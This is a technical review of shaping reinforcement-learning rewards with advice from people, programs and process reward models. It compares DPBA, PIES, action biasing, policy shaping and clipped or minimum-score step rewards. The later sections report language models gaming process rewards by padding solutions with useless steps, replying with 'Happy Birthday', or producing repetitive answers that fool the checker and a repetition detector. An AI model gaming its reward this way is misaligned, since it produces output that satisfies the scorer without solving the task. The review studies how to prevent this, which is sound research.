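People usually find it easier to say "good" or "bad" than to choose potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), which accepts any bounded advice reward and learns a potential from it. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that DPBA can change the optimal policy even when all the potentials start at zero, contrary to what Harutyunyan and colleagues had claimed.

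DPBA learns a potential for every state and action in the same way that an agent learns values, but from the advisor's reward with its sign reversed. Each potential therefore approaches minus the total discounted advice that the agent can expect after taking that action. Once the potentials settle, they satisfy

Φ(s, a) = −advisor's reward(s, a) + γ · Φ(s′, a′)

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advisor's reward(s, a). The left-hand side is the reward the agent receives, so the agent gets exactly what the advisor wanted to give. Expressing the advice as a change in potential has not removed any loops.

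In the corridor, suppose the advisor gives a reward of 20 for the step from A to B and no reward for any other step. If the agent circles between A and B, the potential settles at −105.3 for going from A to B and at −94.7 for going from B to A. The agent then receives 0.9 × (−94.7) + 105.3 = 20 for the step from A to B, and 0.9 × (−105.3) + 94.7 = 0 for the step back. Circling from B is worth 94.7 in composite reward and going to G is worth 81, so the agent keeps circling.

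The mistake in the original proof concerns the correction that action-dependent potentials require:

1. The advice rewards from the current step onward add up to −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the potential when the agent makes its choice.
2. The composite value of an action is therefore its task value minus Φₜ(s, a).
3. Harutyunyan and colleagues used Φ₀, the potential at the very beginning of learning. This is correct only for the first state and action that the agent encounters.
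4. Since Φ₀ was zero everywhere, they concluded that the agent could ignore the correction. But the later potentials are not zero, and they differ between actions.

Adding the current potential stops the agent from circling in the corridor. The corrected value of going back is 94.7 − 94.7 = 0, below the 81 for going forward.

Harutyunyan and colleagues had tested DPBA with good advice on a 20-by-20 grid and on cart-pole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. Behboudian and colleagues confirmed that DPBA learned faster with this advice than an agent did without any. The earlier tests had not included bad advice, so they could not have exposed the flaw.

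Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice on a four-cell grid. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and the advisor gave 1 for moves away from it. Even with a discount factor as low as 0.3, an agent next to the goal gets only 1 for finishing, while stepping away and coming back forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10.

On average over 50 runs, the agents with DPBA did not settle on the shortest route. More random exploration at the start didn't help. Agents without advice and agents that added the current potential before choosing an action both found the shortest route.

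However, the correction removed the benefit of good advice. When the advisor in the four-cell grid rewarded moves toward the goal, agents with the corrected method learned more slowly than agents without advice. The potentials change as soon as the agent receives advice, but the learned values take longer to adjust.

For example, suppose the advisor in the corridor gives a reward of 10 for going from B to C. The agent has not yet reached G, and all its values and potentials start at zero. With the learning rates that Behboudian and colleagues used for this test, 0.2 for values and 0.1 for potentials, the first step from B to C lowers that step's potential to −1. The agent's reward for the step still comes from the old potentials, so it is zero and the learned value stays at zero. The corrected value is now 0 − 1 = −1, while the value for going back to A is still zero. The advisor's reward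 has therefore made the agent less likely to repeat the step. After a second try, the corrected value falls to −1.7.

The experiment with good advice was very small, and each method used the learning rates that worked best for it, so the results don't show how large the slowdown would be in other tasks. But the delay comes from the method itself, so a larger task would not remove it. Behboudian and colleagues suggested a separate method, PIES, in which the advice guides the choice of action for a while and then fades.

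### Bonuses that the agent pays back

Forbes and colleagues developed several corrections for extra rewards that don't come from a potential. They designed the corrections mainly for exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for finding something new, but the calculations also apply to an advisor's rewards. Bahrpeyma compares the methods and their assumptions.

In potential-based intrinsic motivation, or PBIM (2024), the potential is the negative of the extra reward the agent can expect during the rest of the episode. The agent receives each bonus as usual, and the last step subtracts the expected total. If an agent in the corridor receives 20 for its first step and reaches G on its third, the last step subtracts 20 / 0.9² = 24.7, which equals 20 when discounted to the start.

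PBIM requires that episodes have a fixed end and that the extra reward for a step not depend on the agent's later actions. As Bahrpeyma states the conditions, the discounted total of the extra rewards must also be the same whatever the agent does. This condition is hard to meet for an advisor who praises particular steps, because an agent can usually collect more praise by repeating them.

Generalized Reward Matching (2024) subtracts the bonuses the agent has received from its later rewards. The designer chooses when to subtract each bonus, and the amount subtracted grows by a factor of 1/γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 20 becomes a subtraction of 22.2 after one step or 24.7 after two. An agent that goes back and forth between A and B loses every bonus it collects in this way, so its discounted advice rewards add up to zero.

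The schedule must subtract every bonus in full before the episode ends, but not before the agent has received it. The method therefore applies only to tasks that end. The subtraction must also come late enough for the agent to learn from the bonus, because an immediate subtraction cancels the advice. With a longer delay, two visits to the same state can bring different deductions, depending on which bonuses have yet to be subtracted, and an ordinary table of values can't distinguish these visits.

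Forbes and colleagues tested this approach in small grids with rare task rewards. Agents learned suboptimal policies with uncorrected exploration bonuses, while the corrected rewards preserved the optimal policies. Bahrpeyma lists the work as a preprint.

Their later method, ADOPS, needs neither a final step nor a fixed total of extra rewards, because it corrects each reward using estimates of task value. These estimates let it go beyond potentials without contradicting the converse theorem. According to Bahrpeyma, the earlier corrections did no better on Montezuma's Revenge than exploration without added reward, while ADOPS kept the benefit of the bonuses.

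### Potentials that rise over training

Lidayan and colleagues (2025) took a different approach and let the potential depend on everything the agent has experienced. Their model is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP, in which a state includes both the agent's situation and what it knows about the environment. Exploring can therefore have value in itself, because it moves the agent to a state with more knowledge. If hₜ is the agent's history up to time t, the extra reward is

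γ · Φ(hₜ) − Φ(hₜ₋₁)

Bahrpeyma describes two results for these rewards. One concerns meta-reinforcement learning, in which a designer looks for a learning algorithm that performs well across many possible environments. An algorithm is Bayes-optimal if it earns the highest expected return given the designer's beliefs about those environments. Lidayan and colleagues proved that a reward of this form preserves the Bayes-optimal algorithm, and that no other form is guaranteed to do so.

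The result for ordinary reinforcement learning is weaker and requires a potential that never falls during training and never exceeds some fixed limit. For any margin ε, the agent's task return then stays within ε of the best possible after some point in training. The increases in such a potential must eventually become negligible, so they can't keep rewarding the agent for the wrong behaviour.

The number of different states the agent has visited is a potential of this kind. In the corridor it can't go above four, and circling between A and B doesn't increase it. The total praise the agent has received doesn't qualify. It never falls if the advisor gives no penalties, but the advisor can raise it without limit by repeatedly praising the step from A to B.

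This guarantee also puts no limit on how long the potential takes to level off. Until it does, the agent can give up more than ε of its task return.

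## Advice that fades or only guides action choice

Potentials keep the advice reward from changing the task by restricting the reward's form. A designer can instead accept advice in any form and reduce its weight over time, or use it only to choose actions and leave it out of the reward.

### When the weight falls to zero

The simplest version multiplies the advice reward by a weight *w* that falls to zero during training:

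composite reward = task reward + w · advice reward

Suppose the advisor in the corridor gives a reward of 20 for each step from A to B. Circling beats finishing while 20*w* is above 17.1, so it stops being optimal once *w* falls below 0.855. For any other pattern of advice between 0 and 20, the single cap of 1.54 gives a safe weight of 1.54/20 = 0.077. A designer who knew that figure could stop lowering the weight there. A weight that keeps falling to zero eventually drops below the safe level even if the designer doesn't know it.

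Fading the advice over time works only if the raw advice is bounded. If the advisor doubles the bonus every time its weight halves, the weighted bonus never shrinks and can keep the agent circling forever.

Fading restores the old optimal policy, but the agent still has to learn it. Convergence proofs for tables of values require continued exploration, as Watkins's proof does, and also put conditions on the learning rates. For each state and action, the rates must add up to infinity, so that the agent can correct an error of any size, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that random variation averages out. With Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including random moves, the agent must also explore less and less for that behaviour to become optimal. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in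 Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) relies on a convergence proof of this kind by Singh and colleagues (2000).

Exploration can fade too fast. If the agent makes a random move with probability 1/*n* on its *n*th visit to a state, the probabilities add up without limit, so it never stops exploring. With 1/*n*², it makes only about 1.6 random moves in that state on average, however long it trains.

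An agent that doesn't explore enough can keep a habit after the advice that caused it ends. Suppose the agent has circled until its estimate for going back from B is 94.7, and then the bonuses stop. If it has already learned that going forward is worth 81, it needs about 20 more laps at a learning rate of 0.1 before it goes forward. If it has never reached G and no longer explores, it circles forever, because its estimate for going back shrinks but stays above zero, which is its estimate for going forward.

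Learning rates that shrink over time also prolong the habit. If an agent values a step by averaging all the rewards it has ever received for it, then after 1,000 bonuses of 20, it must repeat the step 19,000 times without reward before the average falls to 1.

### Advice that the agent stores and later drops

The weight on stored advice can also fade. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) let an agent remember what its advisor said about a state and reuse it on later visits, so the advisor need not repeat it. The agent reuses stored advice with a probability that starts at 80 per cent and falls by 5 per cent each episode, and otherwise chooses for itself.

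They tested this on the mountain car task with simulated advisors. One advisor recommended actions on about 47 per cent of steps and was right about 95 per cent of the time, rates taken from an earlier trial with people. An agent that always obeyed its stored advice did well for the first few episodes, but as it accumulated wrong recommendations, it could no longer build enough momentum to climb the hill and got stuck. The agent that gradually dropped the advice did better than both this agent and one without advice. Storing the advice also reduced the advisor's work from about 134,590 recommendations per experiment to 255.

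Fading the advice did not always prevent failure. Some of the simulated advisors judged the agent's last action with a bonus or penalty instead of recommending the next one. When about 48 per cent of these judgements were right, the agent that stored and faded them still learned faster than an agent without advice. At 24 per cent, it failed to solve the task, although it received only 47 judgements per experiment on average. Bignold and colleagues attribute the failure to the low accuracy. Values learned from the bad judgements may also have persisted after the judgements faded, as in the corridor.

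In another test, the advisor knew what to do only in a few states at the bottom of the valley. Agents given this advice ended up behaving worse than an agent given none, and Bignold and colleagues suspect that the advice faded too slowly.

### PIES

Leftover bonuses are a problem because the agent has mixed them into its task values. PIES, or policy invariant explicit shaping, keeps the two apart. Behboudian and colleagues proposed it after they found the flaw in DPBA. A PIES agent learns one set of values from the task reward and another from the advisor's reward, then takes the action with the highest

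task value + w · advice value

When the weight reaches zero, the old bonuses immediately stop affecting the agent's choices. Suppose an agent in B has been circling but has also learned what G is worth. Its task value for going back is about 0, because circling earns no task reward, and its task value for going forward is 81. It goes forward at once, without the 20 extra laps. An agent that has never found G still has nothing to compare and needs to explore.

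While the weight is positive, PIES gives no special protection against loops. Both sets of values describe the policy the agent is following and use the same discount factor, so their weighted sum is the value of that policy under the composite reward. Once the values settle, the agent in the corridor circles whenever *w* is above 0.855, as it would if the advice were part of the reward.

How long circling stays optimal depends on how quickly the weight on the advice falls. Behboudian and colleagues start the weight at 1 and reduce it by 1/C after each episode. A bonus of 20 then makes circling optimal in only the first episode if C = 5, but in the first eight if C = 50. Episodes also need a time limit, because otherwise a circling agent would never finish the first one and the weight would never fall.

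In the four-cell grid that exposed the flaw in DPBA, the PIES agents found the shortest route even when the advisor rewarded moves away from the goal. With good advice, they learned only slightly faster than agents without advice, because the task takes few episodes to learn anyway. Behboudian and colleagues chose C = 5 for the bad advice and C = 50 for the good advice, but a designer who knows which kind of advice to expect has little need for a method that handles both.

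They also tested PIES on the 20-by-20 grid and on cart-pole, with C = 100 and C = 200. PIES learned faster than an agent without advice in both tasks, but the corrected version of DPBA did not. The advice in these larger tests was always good, so the results don't show how long a bad advisor could delay an agent in a task where the goal is hard to find.

Even the good advice in the large grid may have contained a loop. Its formula gives a reward of 1 for every move right or down, including a move right by an agent already at the right-hand wall. If such a move leaves the agent where it is, as in the four-cell grid, the agent can collect 1 on every step, while it gets the goal's reward of 1 only once. Without fading, this advice could have kept the agent at the wall.

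### Learning whether to listen

The schedule in PIES has to be set in advance, but Satsangi and Behboudian let the agent decide whether to follow the advice. At the start of each episode, the agent picks either a policy based on its task values or one based on its advice values, and at the end it observes the task return. Choosing between the policies is a two-armed bandit problem, the standard model of choosing repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs.

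Ordinary bandit methods assume that average payoffs stay the same, but the task policy improves as the agent learns. This matters most when advice is friendly but suboptimal. In one test, an agent started in a corner of a 20-by-20 grid, lost 0.1 per step and received 100 for reaching the opposite corner. The friendly advisor rewarded every move east, toward a nearer exit worth 5.

An agent that follows this advice takes about 20 steps and earns about 3. The best route takes about 40 steps and earns about 96, but an untrained agent that wanders until the time limit of 2,000 steps earns −200, so the advice looks excellent on early results. A simple bandit, which usually picks the option with the better average and occasionally picks at random, stayed with the friendly advice.

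Satsangi and Behboudian proposed three alternatives, together called Bandit-PIES:

- **LPIES** picks each policy half the time until the advice policy has the lower average return, then drops the advice for good.
- **RPIES** also alternates at random, but predicts future returns with small neural networks that can only forecast improvement or no change. It drops the advice when even an optimistic estimate for it is below a cautious estimate for the task policy.
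- **UPIES** uses the same kind of forecast and always picks the policy with the higher optimistic estimate.

With friendly advice, UPIES found the best route almost as quickly as an agent without advice, and RPIES found it more slowly. All three methods learned faster with good advice. An adversarial advisor, which rewarded moves west and north, slightly distracted UPIES and RPIES, while LPIES dropped the advice from the start. The methods sped up learning on cart-pole with a trained neural network as the advisor, and UPIES did so on the video game Pong.

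A bad advisor can still waste many episodes. Suppose the task policy earns −200 in each of its first 100 episodes and 96 in each later one. Its average does not pass the friendly advisor's average of 3 until it has run another 219 episodes, and LPIES gives the advisor about as many episodes in the meantime. LPIES also never retries an advisor who starts badly and later improves.

An advisor who starts well and gets worse is harder for RPIES and UPIES, because their forecasts rule out a decline. Their analysis also assumes that what the agent learns under one policy does not affect the other's returns. Satsangi and Behboudian call these assumptions strong and say the way the methods calculate uncertainty needs improvement. They tested only advisors whose rules did not change.

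### Adding human reward at the moment of choice

The advice value in PIES includes future advice, so praise for the step from A to B still gives an agent in B a reason to return to A. Considering only the advisor's opinion of the action the agent is about to take can remove that reason. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011) compared the two approaches in a system called TAMER+RL.

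TAMER fits a model to a trainer's feedback and predicts how much reward the trainer would give for each action. In an earlier study, Knox and Stone had tried eight ways of combining a finished model of this kind with ordinary reinforcement learning, and four of them improved on learning from the task reward alone. The 2011 study took two of these and let the trainer step in during learning. One method, which they call shaping rewards, adds the predicted human reward to the task reward. The other, action biasing, leaves the reward alone and takes the action with the highest

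task value + weight · predicted human reward

The agent received a reward of −1 for every step until the car reached the top of a hill, with γ = 1. Two of the researchers acted as trainers. Each gave feedback for ten episodes, starting after 0, 20 or 60 episodes, and the agent then continued alone until it had completed 500. There were 120 sessions.

Action biasing did significantly better than learning without a trainer, both over the whole run and over the last 100 episodes, no matter when the training began. Shaping rewards helped at first, but performance collapsed within 50 episodes of the trainer leaving and took about 100 episodes to recover. In one session with shaping rewards, the trainer could not get the car to the goal within 2,500 steps and gave up.

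Knox and colleagues attribute the delay to how values spread. At first, predicted praise affects only the actions that earn it. As the agent updates its estimates, the value of that praise spreads to earlier actions that lead toward it, and the agent begins to pursue praise. Action biasing prevents this by giving human reward a discount factor of zero, while the task reward keeps its discount factor of 1. The explanation fits the later experiments in which trainers' feedback led agents into loops at high discount factors.

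In the corridor, action biasing makes a bonus of 20 for the step from A to B harmless, because the bonus affects only the choice in A. A bonus larger than the action gap of 15.39 for the step from B back to A would still make an agent with optimal task values turn back. If all advice lies in a range of width *L*, the best action stays best whenever *L* is smaller than the smallest action gap. The limit for the original corridor is therefore 15.39, ten times the limit of 1.54 that applies when advice enters the reward, because the agent counts the advice once instead of on every future step.

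If the range is wider than that, the agent can lose up to *L* with each choice, and the total value loss can reach L/(1 − γ), the same bound as for a composite reward. Action biasing therefore raises the level at which advice does harm, but an advisor with a large enough weight can still keep the agent from the goal.

Some of the trainers' models had such serious mistakes that an agent following the model alone would have circled forever from certain starting positions. With action biasing, agents with these models averaged between −99 and −103 per episode, about the same as the −98 to −104 of agents whose models led to the goal. The task reward probably helped. Each lap lost more reward, so the task values for circling kept falling until the trainer's bias could no longer outweigh them. Moves in the corridor carry no penalty, so circling there would not lose the agent any reward.

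The weight on the human model depends on how recently the trainer has given feedback in similar states. With no further feedback, it falls to about a tenth over 100 episodes. A trainer can therefore return at any time and have an effect, but a mistaken trainer who keeps giving feedback also keeps their influence. The experiment did not test this case, since each trainer stopped after ten episodes.

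### Feedback as evidence about the right action

Action biasing still needs to turn "right" into a number on the same scale as the task values. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), avoid this conversion. Their method, Advise, treats each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. It has one setting, *C*, the probability that a label is correct. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a right action is

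C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one "right" gives a probability of 0.8, and three give 0.985. An equal number of "right" and "wrong" labels gives 0.5, the same as no feedback. Griffith and colleagues assume that the advisor has exactly one action in mind for each state, so a label for one action also counts as evidence about the others. The weight of each action *a* becomes

C^Δ(a) · (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

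The agent estimates from its own experience how likely each action is to be the best. It multiplies these probabilities by those from the feedback and scales the results to add up to 1. The feedback labels never enter its return, so it can't accumulate them by going round a loop.

Suppose the advisor in the corridor wrongly labels going back from B as "right" three times. With C = 0.8, the feedback alone makes going back 64 times as likely as going forward to be the best action. If experience has made the agent 99.9 per cent sure that going forward is better, it still goes forward with a probability of 94 per cent. But each further mistake multiplies the odds in favour of going back by 4. After five mistakes in total, the agent is about equally likely to take either action, and after six, it usually goes back.

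The formula treats each label as new evidence with an independent chance of error. A person who has misunderstood the task makes the same mistake every time, so repetition makes the agent more certain without adding any information. Advise also keeps its count after the advisor leaves. The agent's own experience can eventually outweigh a fixed count, but only if the agent tries the other action often enough to learn from it.

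Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three other methods in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. Besides shaping rewards and action biasing, they included control sharing, which sometimes hands the whole choice to the advisor. A program gave the feedback, so they could control how often it came and how often it was correct. They scored total reward over 300 episodes on a scale where 0 is the result without advice and 1 is the maximum possible:

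| Method | Pac-Man, always correct | Frogger, always correct | Pac-Man, 80% correct | Frogger, 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Shaping rewards | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

The program labelled every action in the first two columns and half of them in the last two. Advise did best in three of the four columns.

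In another condition, every action received a label, but only 55 per cent of the labels were correct. The headings and settings in the published results conflict on which scores belong to this condition. In their discussion, Griffith and colleagues attribute the worst scores to it, including −2.87 for control sharing in Pac-Man. Advise scored −0.01 in the same Pac-Man test, close to the result without advice, as expected because it gives very little weight to labels barely better than chance.

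Shaping rewards caused loops in both games. In Frogger, the agent could get stuck permanently whenever "right" was worth more than 1, so the researchers had to keep it at 1, even though reaching the other side of the road was worth 500. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring cells until a ghost chased it away.

Advise needs a good estimate of *C*. When the labels were 80 per cent correct, the agent learned about as slowly with an estimate of 55 per cent as it did without advice. An estimate of 100 per cent sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimates can lead to suboptimal policies, especially when feedback is rare. With *C* set to 1, a single mistaken "wrong" label rules out an action until another label cancels it.

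If an advisor is wrong 80 per cent of the time and *C* is set to 0.2, the agent can learn from the advice by doing roughly the opposite. The advice is dangerous when the advisor is usually wrong but *C* is set above 0.5. Griffith and colleagues left estimating *C* during learning to future work, and their simulated advisor made only random mistakes.

### Weights learned from the task return

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let the agent find out for itself how far to trust the advice. They keep the advice in the reward, but give it a separate weight for each state and action:

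composite reward(s, a) = task reward(s, a) + z(s, a) · advice reward(s, a)

Learning alternates between two levels. The lower level improves the policy for the composite reward with the current weights. The upper level then adjusts the weights to try to raise the task return of the resulting policy. A weight can grow, shrink or become negative, and a negative weight turns the advisor's bonuses into penalties.

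The hard part is working out how a small change in a weight would affect the policy. Hu and colleagues tried three approximations. The first makes the weights an extra input to the policy, so the program can calculate their effect directly. The second is based on how the last policy update would have differed under slightly different weights, and the third also includes earlier updates.

They tested these methods on cart-pole with a maximum of 200 steps per episode. When the advisor rewarded pushes that kept the pole upright, the average weights in one version of the task rose from 1 to about 1.5 with the second method and 1.8 with the third. In a version with only a few possible pushes, an agent without advice reached about 170 steps, and agents with weighted advice reached nearly 200.

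When the advisor instead penalised the pushes that helped, the average weights became negative. In the version with continuously variable pushes, the second and third methods recovered to about 180 steps, close to the result for an agent without advice, and the first reached 130. Agents that simply added the harmful advice to the task reward performed badly throughout, as did agents using DPBA. New agents that started with the learned negative weights did better than agents without advice.

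Random advice was harder to correct. In the version with a few possible pushes, the best result with random advice was about 150 steps, below the 170 that an agent reached without any advice. When all the advice was good or all of it was bad, a single weight for the whole task learned faster than separate weights. Separate weights did better when the advice was good if the pole leaned right and bad if it leaned left.

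Hu and colleagues also gave simulated robots an advice reward that discouraged strong joint movements, although some tasks require them. In one task, a hopping robot first used less force, as advised, and later used more. With the second and third methods, it did far better than robots that received the full advice reward.

These weights have no cap, and there is no proof that they lead to the optimal task policy. The method can stall in the corridor. If the bonus for A → B is 20 and the agent follows the optimal policy for the composite reward, it still circles with a task return of 0 when the weight is reduced from 1 to 0.9. The return rises only when the weight falls below 0.855, so small changes near 1 don't show whether to raise or lower the weight. Hu and colleagues use policies with some randomness, so small changes in the weight can affect the return, but the effect may be weak if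 the agent almost never reaches G.

All their advisors also followed fixed rules. If an advisor changes its behaviour, the weights still reflect its old behaviour. If the agent has learned to reverse an advisor's bad advice, the reversal becomes harmful when the advice improves. Faster updates would shorten this period but would also make the reward less stable while the agent is learning from it. Bahrpeyma lists the relationship between the speed of such changes and the stability of learning as unresolved.

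## Language models and learned reward models as advisors

Researchers who train language models to solve maths problems often combine a task reward with an advice reward. The task reward comes from a program that compares the final answer with the known one. The advice reward comes from a second model, called a process reward model, which scores each step of the solution, often between 0 and 1.

In the terms used for the corridor, the state is the question plus the steps written so far, and an action writes the next step. The text only gets longer, so the model can never return to an earlier state, and there are no positive loops in the strict sense. But it can collect another score by writing a step that adds nothing, which has the same effect as another lap. The methods below also sum rewards without discounting. As in the corridor at γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce the total reward, so the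 model gains from adding any padding with a positive score until the solution reaches its maximum length.

### Padding for a higher score

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model that initially solved 24.9 per cent of the problems in MATH, a standard test. Training on the task reward alone raised this to 30.6 per cent. When they added the raw step scores, accuracy fell to 11.2 per cent after one pass through the training data and continued to fall after that.

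The solutions had filled up with short, useless steps. In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of a number sequence. It wrote steps such as "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97, and went on to steps with just a single word or an emoji. The whole solution earned 146, while a correct answer was worth 5. Even a step with only the word "nothing" scored 0.13, so about 40 such steps would earn as much as solving the problem.

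The way Gao and colleagues trained the process reward model helps explain these scores. For each step in a sample solution, another language model wrote eight continuations, and the step counted as correct if any of them reached the right answer. A continuation can usually still reach the right answer after a pointless step, so the step counts as correct. The resulting score is close to a value, because it estimates whether the model can still succeed after that step. Summing the scores over all steps counts the same possible success repeatedly.

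Two common remedies, subtracting a fixed penalty for each step and adjusting the scores for the length of the solution, did not reliably help. In tests on artificially padded solutions, both could still give a repetitive solution more reward than the original. A fixed penalty would have to be nearly 1 to cancel a useless step's score of 0.97, and a penalty that large would also cancel the reward for useful steps.

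### Clipping and differences

Gao and colleagues proposed two rules of their own. The first, Clip, compares each score with a threshold η:

advice reward = min(score − η, 0)

A step that scores above the threshold adds no reward, and a step that scores below it reduces the reward. The advisor therefore can't raise a solution's total reward, however long the solution is, but it can lower it substantially. With a threshold of η = 0.9, ten steps that each score 0.4 reduce the total by 5, which cancels the entire reward for a correct answer.

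The second rule, Delta, pays the difference between neighbouring scores:

advice reward for step k = score of step k − score of step k + 1

The second-to-last step keeps its whole score. The last step gets no advice reward because the task reward already covers the answer. The differences telescope, so the advice rewards for a whole solution add up to the score of its first step, which is at most 1.

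Delta looks like a potential-based reward, but the subtraction runs the other way, so the remaining advice depends on what the model writes next. From any step onward, it equals the score of that step. Training credits each step with the rewards that follow it, so the model in effect chooses the step with the highest

task value + score of this step

This is the same rule as the action biasing that Knox, Setapen and Stone tested with human trainers, and it has the same weakness. Scores can differ by up to 1 and a correct answer is worth 5, so the rule can choose a higher-scoring step even if that step lowers the chance of a correct answer by almost 20 percentage points.

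Delta also leaves a small incentive to pad. If a useless step scores 0.98 and the next useful one scores 0.93, the model gets slightly more reward by writing the useless step first. Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive when both scores are above the threshold, because both then count as zero.

In the same MATH test, Clip alone reached 30.3 per cent, Delta 30.7 and the combination 31.4, compared with 30.6 for the task reward alone. The rules prevented the collapse, but the advice added less than one percentage point, and Gao and colleagues give a single figure for each method. The combination also beat the task reward alone on the other five models, except for one model on one measure. None of the models had more than 7 billion parameters.

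### Paying only the lowest score

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, changed how the scores combine. When people use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they usually judge each solution by its worst step. Cheng and colleagues used the same rule for training:

advice for the whole solution = lowest step score

In practice, they multiply each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), where the weights sum to 1 and T is small (0.1 in their experiments). Low scores get most of the weight. The total is a weighted average, so it can never exceed the highest step score, however many steps the model writes.

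The table applies each rule to scores from Gao and colleagues' example. The first solution has five steps, which score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93. The second adds three useless steps, which score 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13. The threshold for Clip is 0.9.

| Rule | Five steps | With three useless steps | Most the advisor can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.78 | 5.23 | 1 per step, without limit |
| Clip | 0 | −2.25 | 0 |
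| Delta | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Clip, then Delta | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 0.93 | 0.12 | 1 |

The weighted average penalizes a low-scoring step slightly less than the true minimum does. If a solution has one step that scores 0.8, adding six steps that score 0.98 each raises its overall score to about 0.89.

Cheng and colleagues trained three models and tested them on five sets of competition-level maths problems. The largest difference was between summing the scores and using the new rule. One model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 39.5 per cent before training. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and the average fell to about 30 per cent by step 80. The model had learned to write opening remarks about how to approach a problem, which scored well, and to skip the solution, where it risked making mistakes.

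With the lowest-score rule, step scores alone did about as well as checked answers alone. Cheng and colleagues report averages of 49.3 per cent for step scores and 48.3 per cent for checked answers, but the five results behind the first figure also average 48.3. On one test, training with step scores reached the same accuracy as training with checked answers in about 30 per cent as many training steps.

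Combining step scores with checked answers for a tenth of the problems gave the best results. It raised the average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 53.3 per cent. About nine tenths of that gain came from one test, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60 to 82.5 per cent. The combination was also the best method for the other two models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

Without checked answers, the lowest-score rule only delayed the problem. Around training step 270, the step scores kept rising while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for such a step doesn't account for the lack of a solution after it. A short reply also has few steps that could score badly. Knox and Stone had rejected penalty-only feedback for a similar reason.

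The check on the final answer can fail too. In a run with doubled step scores, the model began producing long, repetitive solutions that the checking program accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried giving these solutions no task reward, but the model learned forms of repetition that their detector missed.

Later work has not settled whether step scores are worth using. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many kinds of step reward, including scores from a language model, checks of intermediate values and measures of the model's uncertainty. None gave a useful learning signal for any of three model sizes on either of two datasets. Rewards that seemed plausible for linear algebra differed substantially from those for logical inference, so each new kind of problem would need its own reward design.

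### Credit only for correct answers

Another way to limit the advisor is to withhold the step rewards unless the outcome is correct. Padding then adds no reward to a wrong solution, but extra length can still increase the reward for a correct one.

Suppose the advisor in the corridor gives a bonus *u* for each step from A to B, but the agent receives all its bonuses only on arrival at G. An agent that starts in A and goes straight to the goal gets 0.9³ × (100 + u). With one extra lap, it gets 0.9⁵ × (100 + 2u), which is more if *u* exceeds 30.6. Without the delay, the threshold was 17.1. The agent also never makes more than four extra laps, however large the bonus, because each lap delays everything it has already earned. At γ = 1 this limit disappears because every lap increases the total reward, so the agent should put off finishing for as long as it can.

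Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Memory-PRM*, use a more selective form of this idea. They train a language model to keep notes on a long conversation. At each turn, the model can write a new entry, merge information into an old one, or skip the turn. After each session, a second language model answers questions from the notes, and its accuracy is the task reward.

The same questions determine the credit for each entry. If the answer is correct, each entry the second model retrieved earns 0.3, or 0.6 if the answer also cited it. The program then deletes a cited entry and reruns the question. If the answer is now wrong, the entry was necessary, and its credit rises to 1. If the original answer was wrong and deleting the entry corrects it, the entry loses 1. An entry that helps with several questions receives only its highest positive credit, so the credit does not grow with the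 number of questions.

On 975 questions about five unseen conversations, a model trained only on the task reward reached 63.4 per cent accuracy. Adding credit for retrieval and citation, along with a learned critic described below, raised this to 70.2, and adding the deletion test raised it to 77.5. When the researchers kept the same number of top credits but gave them to cited entries at random, accuracy was 70.5, so the improvement depends on which entries get the credit.

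The model can still pad its reward by adding versions to an entry that is already useful, because every operation that contributed to an entry receives that entry's full credit. The trained model's entries averaged 6.1 versions, compared with 1.4 for the program whose examples it first learned from. But when Jia and colleagues divided the credit among the versions, the average fell only to 5.4 and accuracy held up, so most of the merging seems to have had another cause.

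### A worst-case bound and a measured share

Few operations receive credit from the deletion test, so Jia and colleagues add a learned critic that scores every decision. They eventually reward each decision to write or merge with the lowest score given to it or to any later write or merge. A skipped turn receives its own score as its reward. These rewards add up over a session, but the conversation fixes the number of decisions, so the model cannot lengthen the session to collect more.

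The critic's scores lie between 0 and 1, and a session has at most 44 decisions. The weight on the scores starts at 1.2 and falls to 0.2, so by the end of training the critic can add at most 0.2 × 44 = 8.8 to any session. Jia and colleagues prove that the best policy for the composite reward loses at most twice this amount:

loss ≤ 2 × weight × highest score × number of decisions = 2 × 0.2 × 1 × 44 = 17.6

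The factor of two allows for errors in both directions. But these scores are never negative, so the critic can't make any policy look worse than it is, and by the same argument the loss is at most 8.8.

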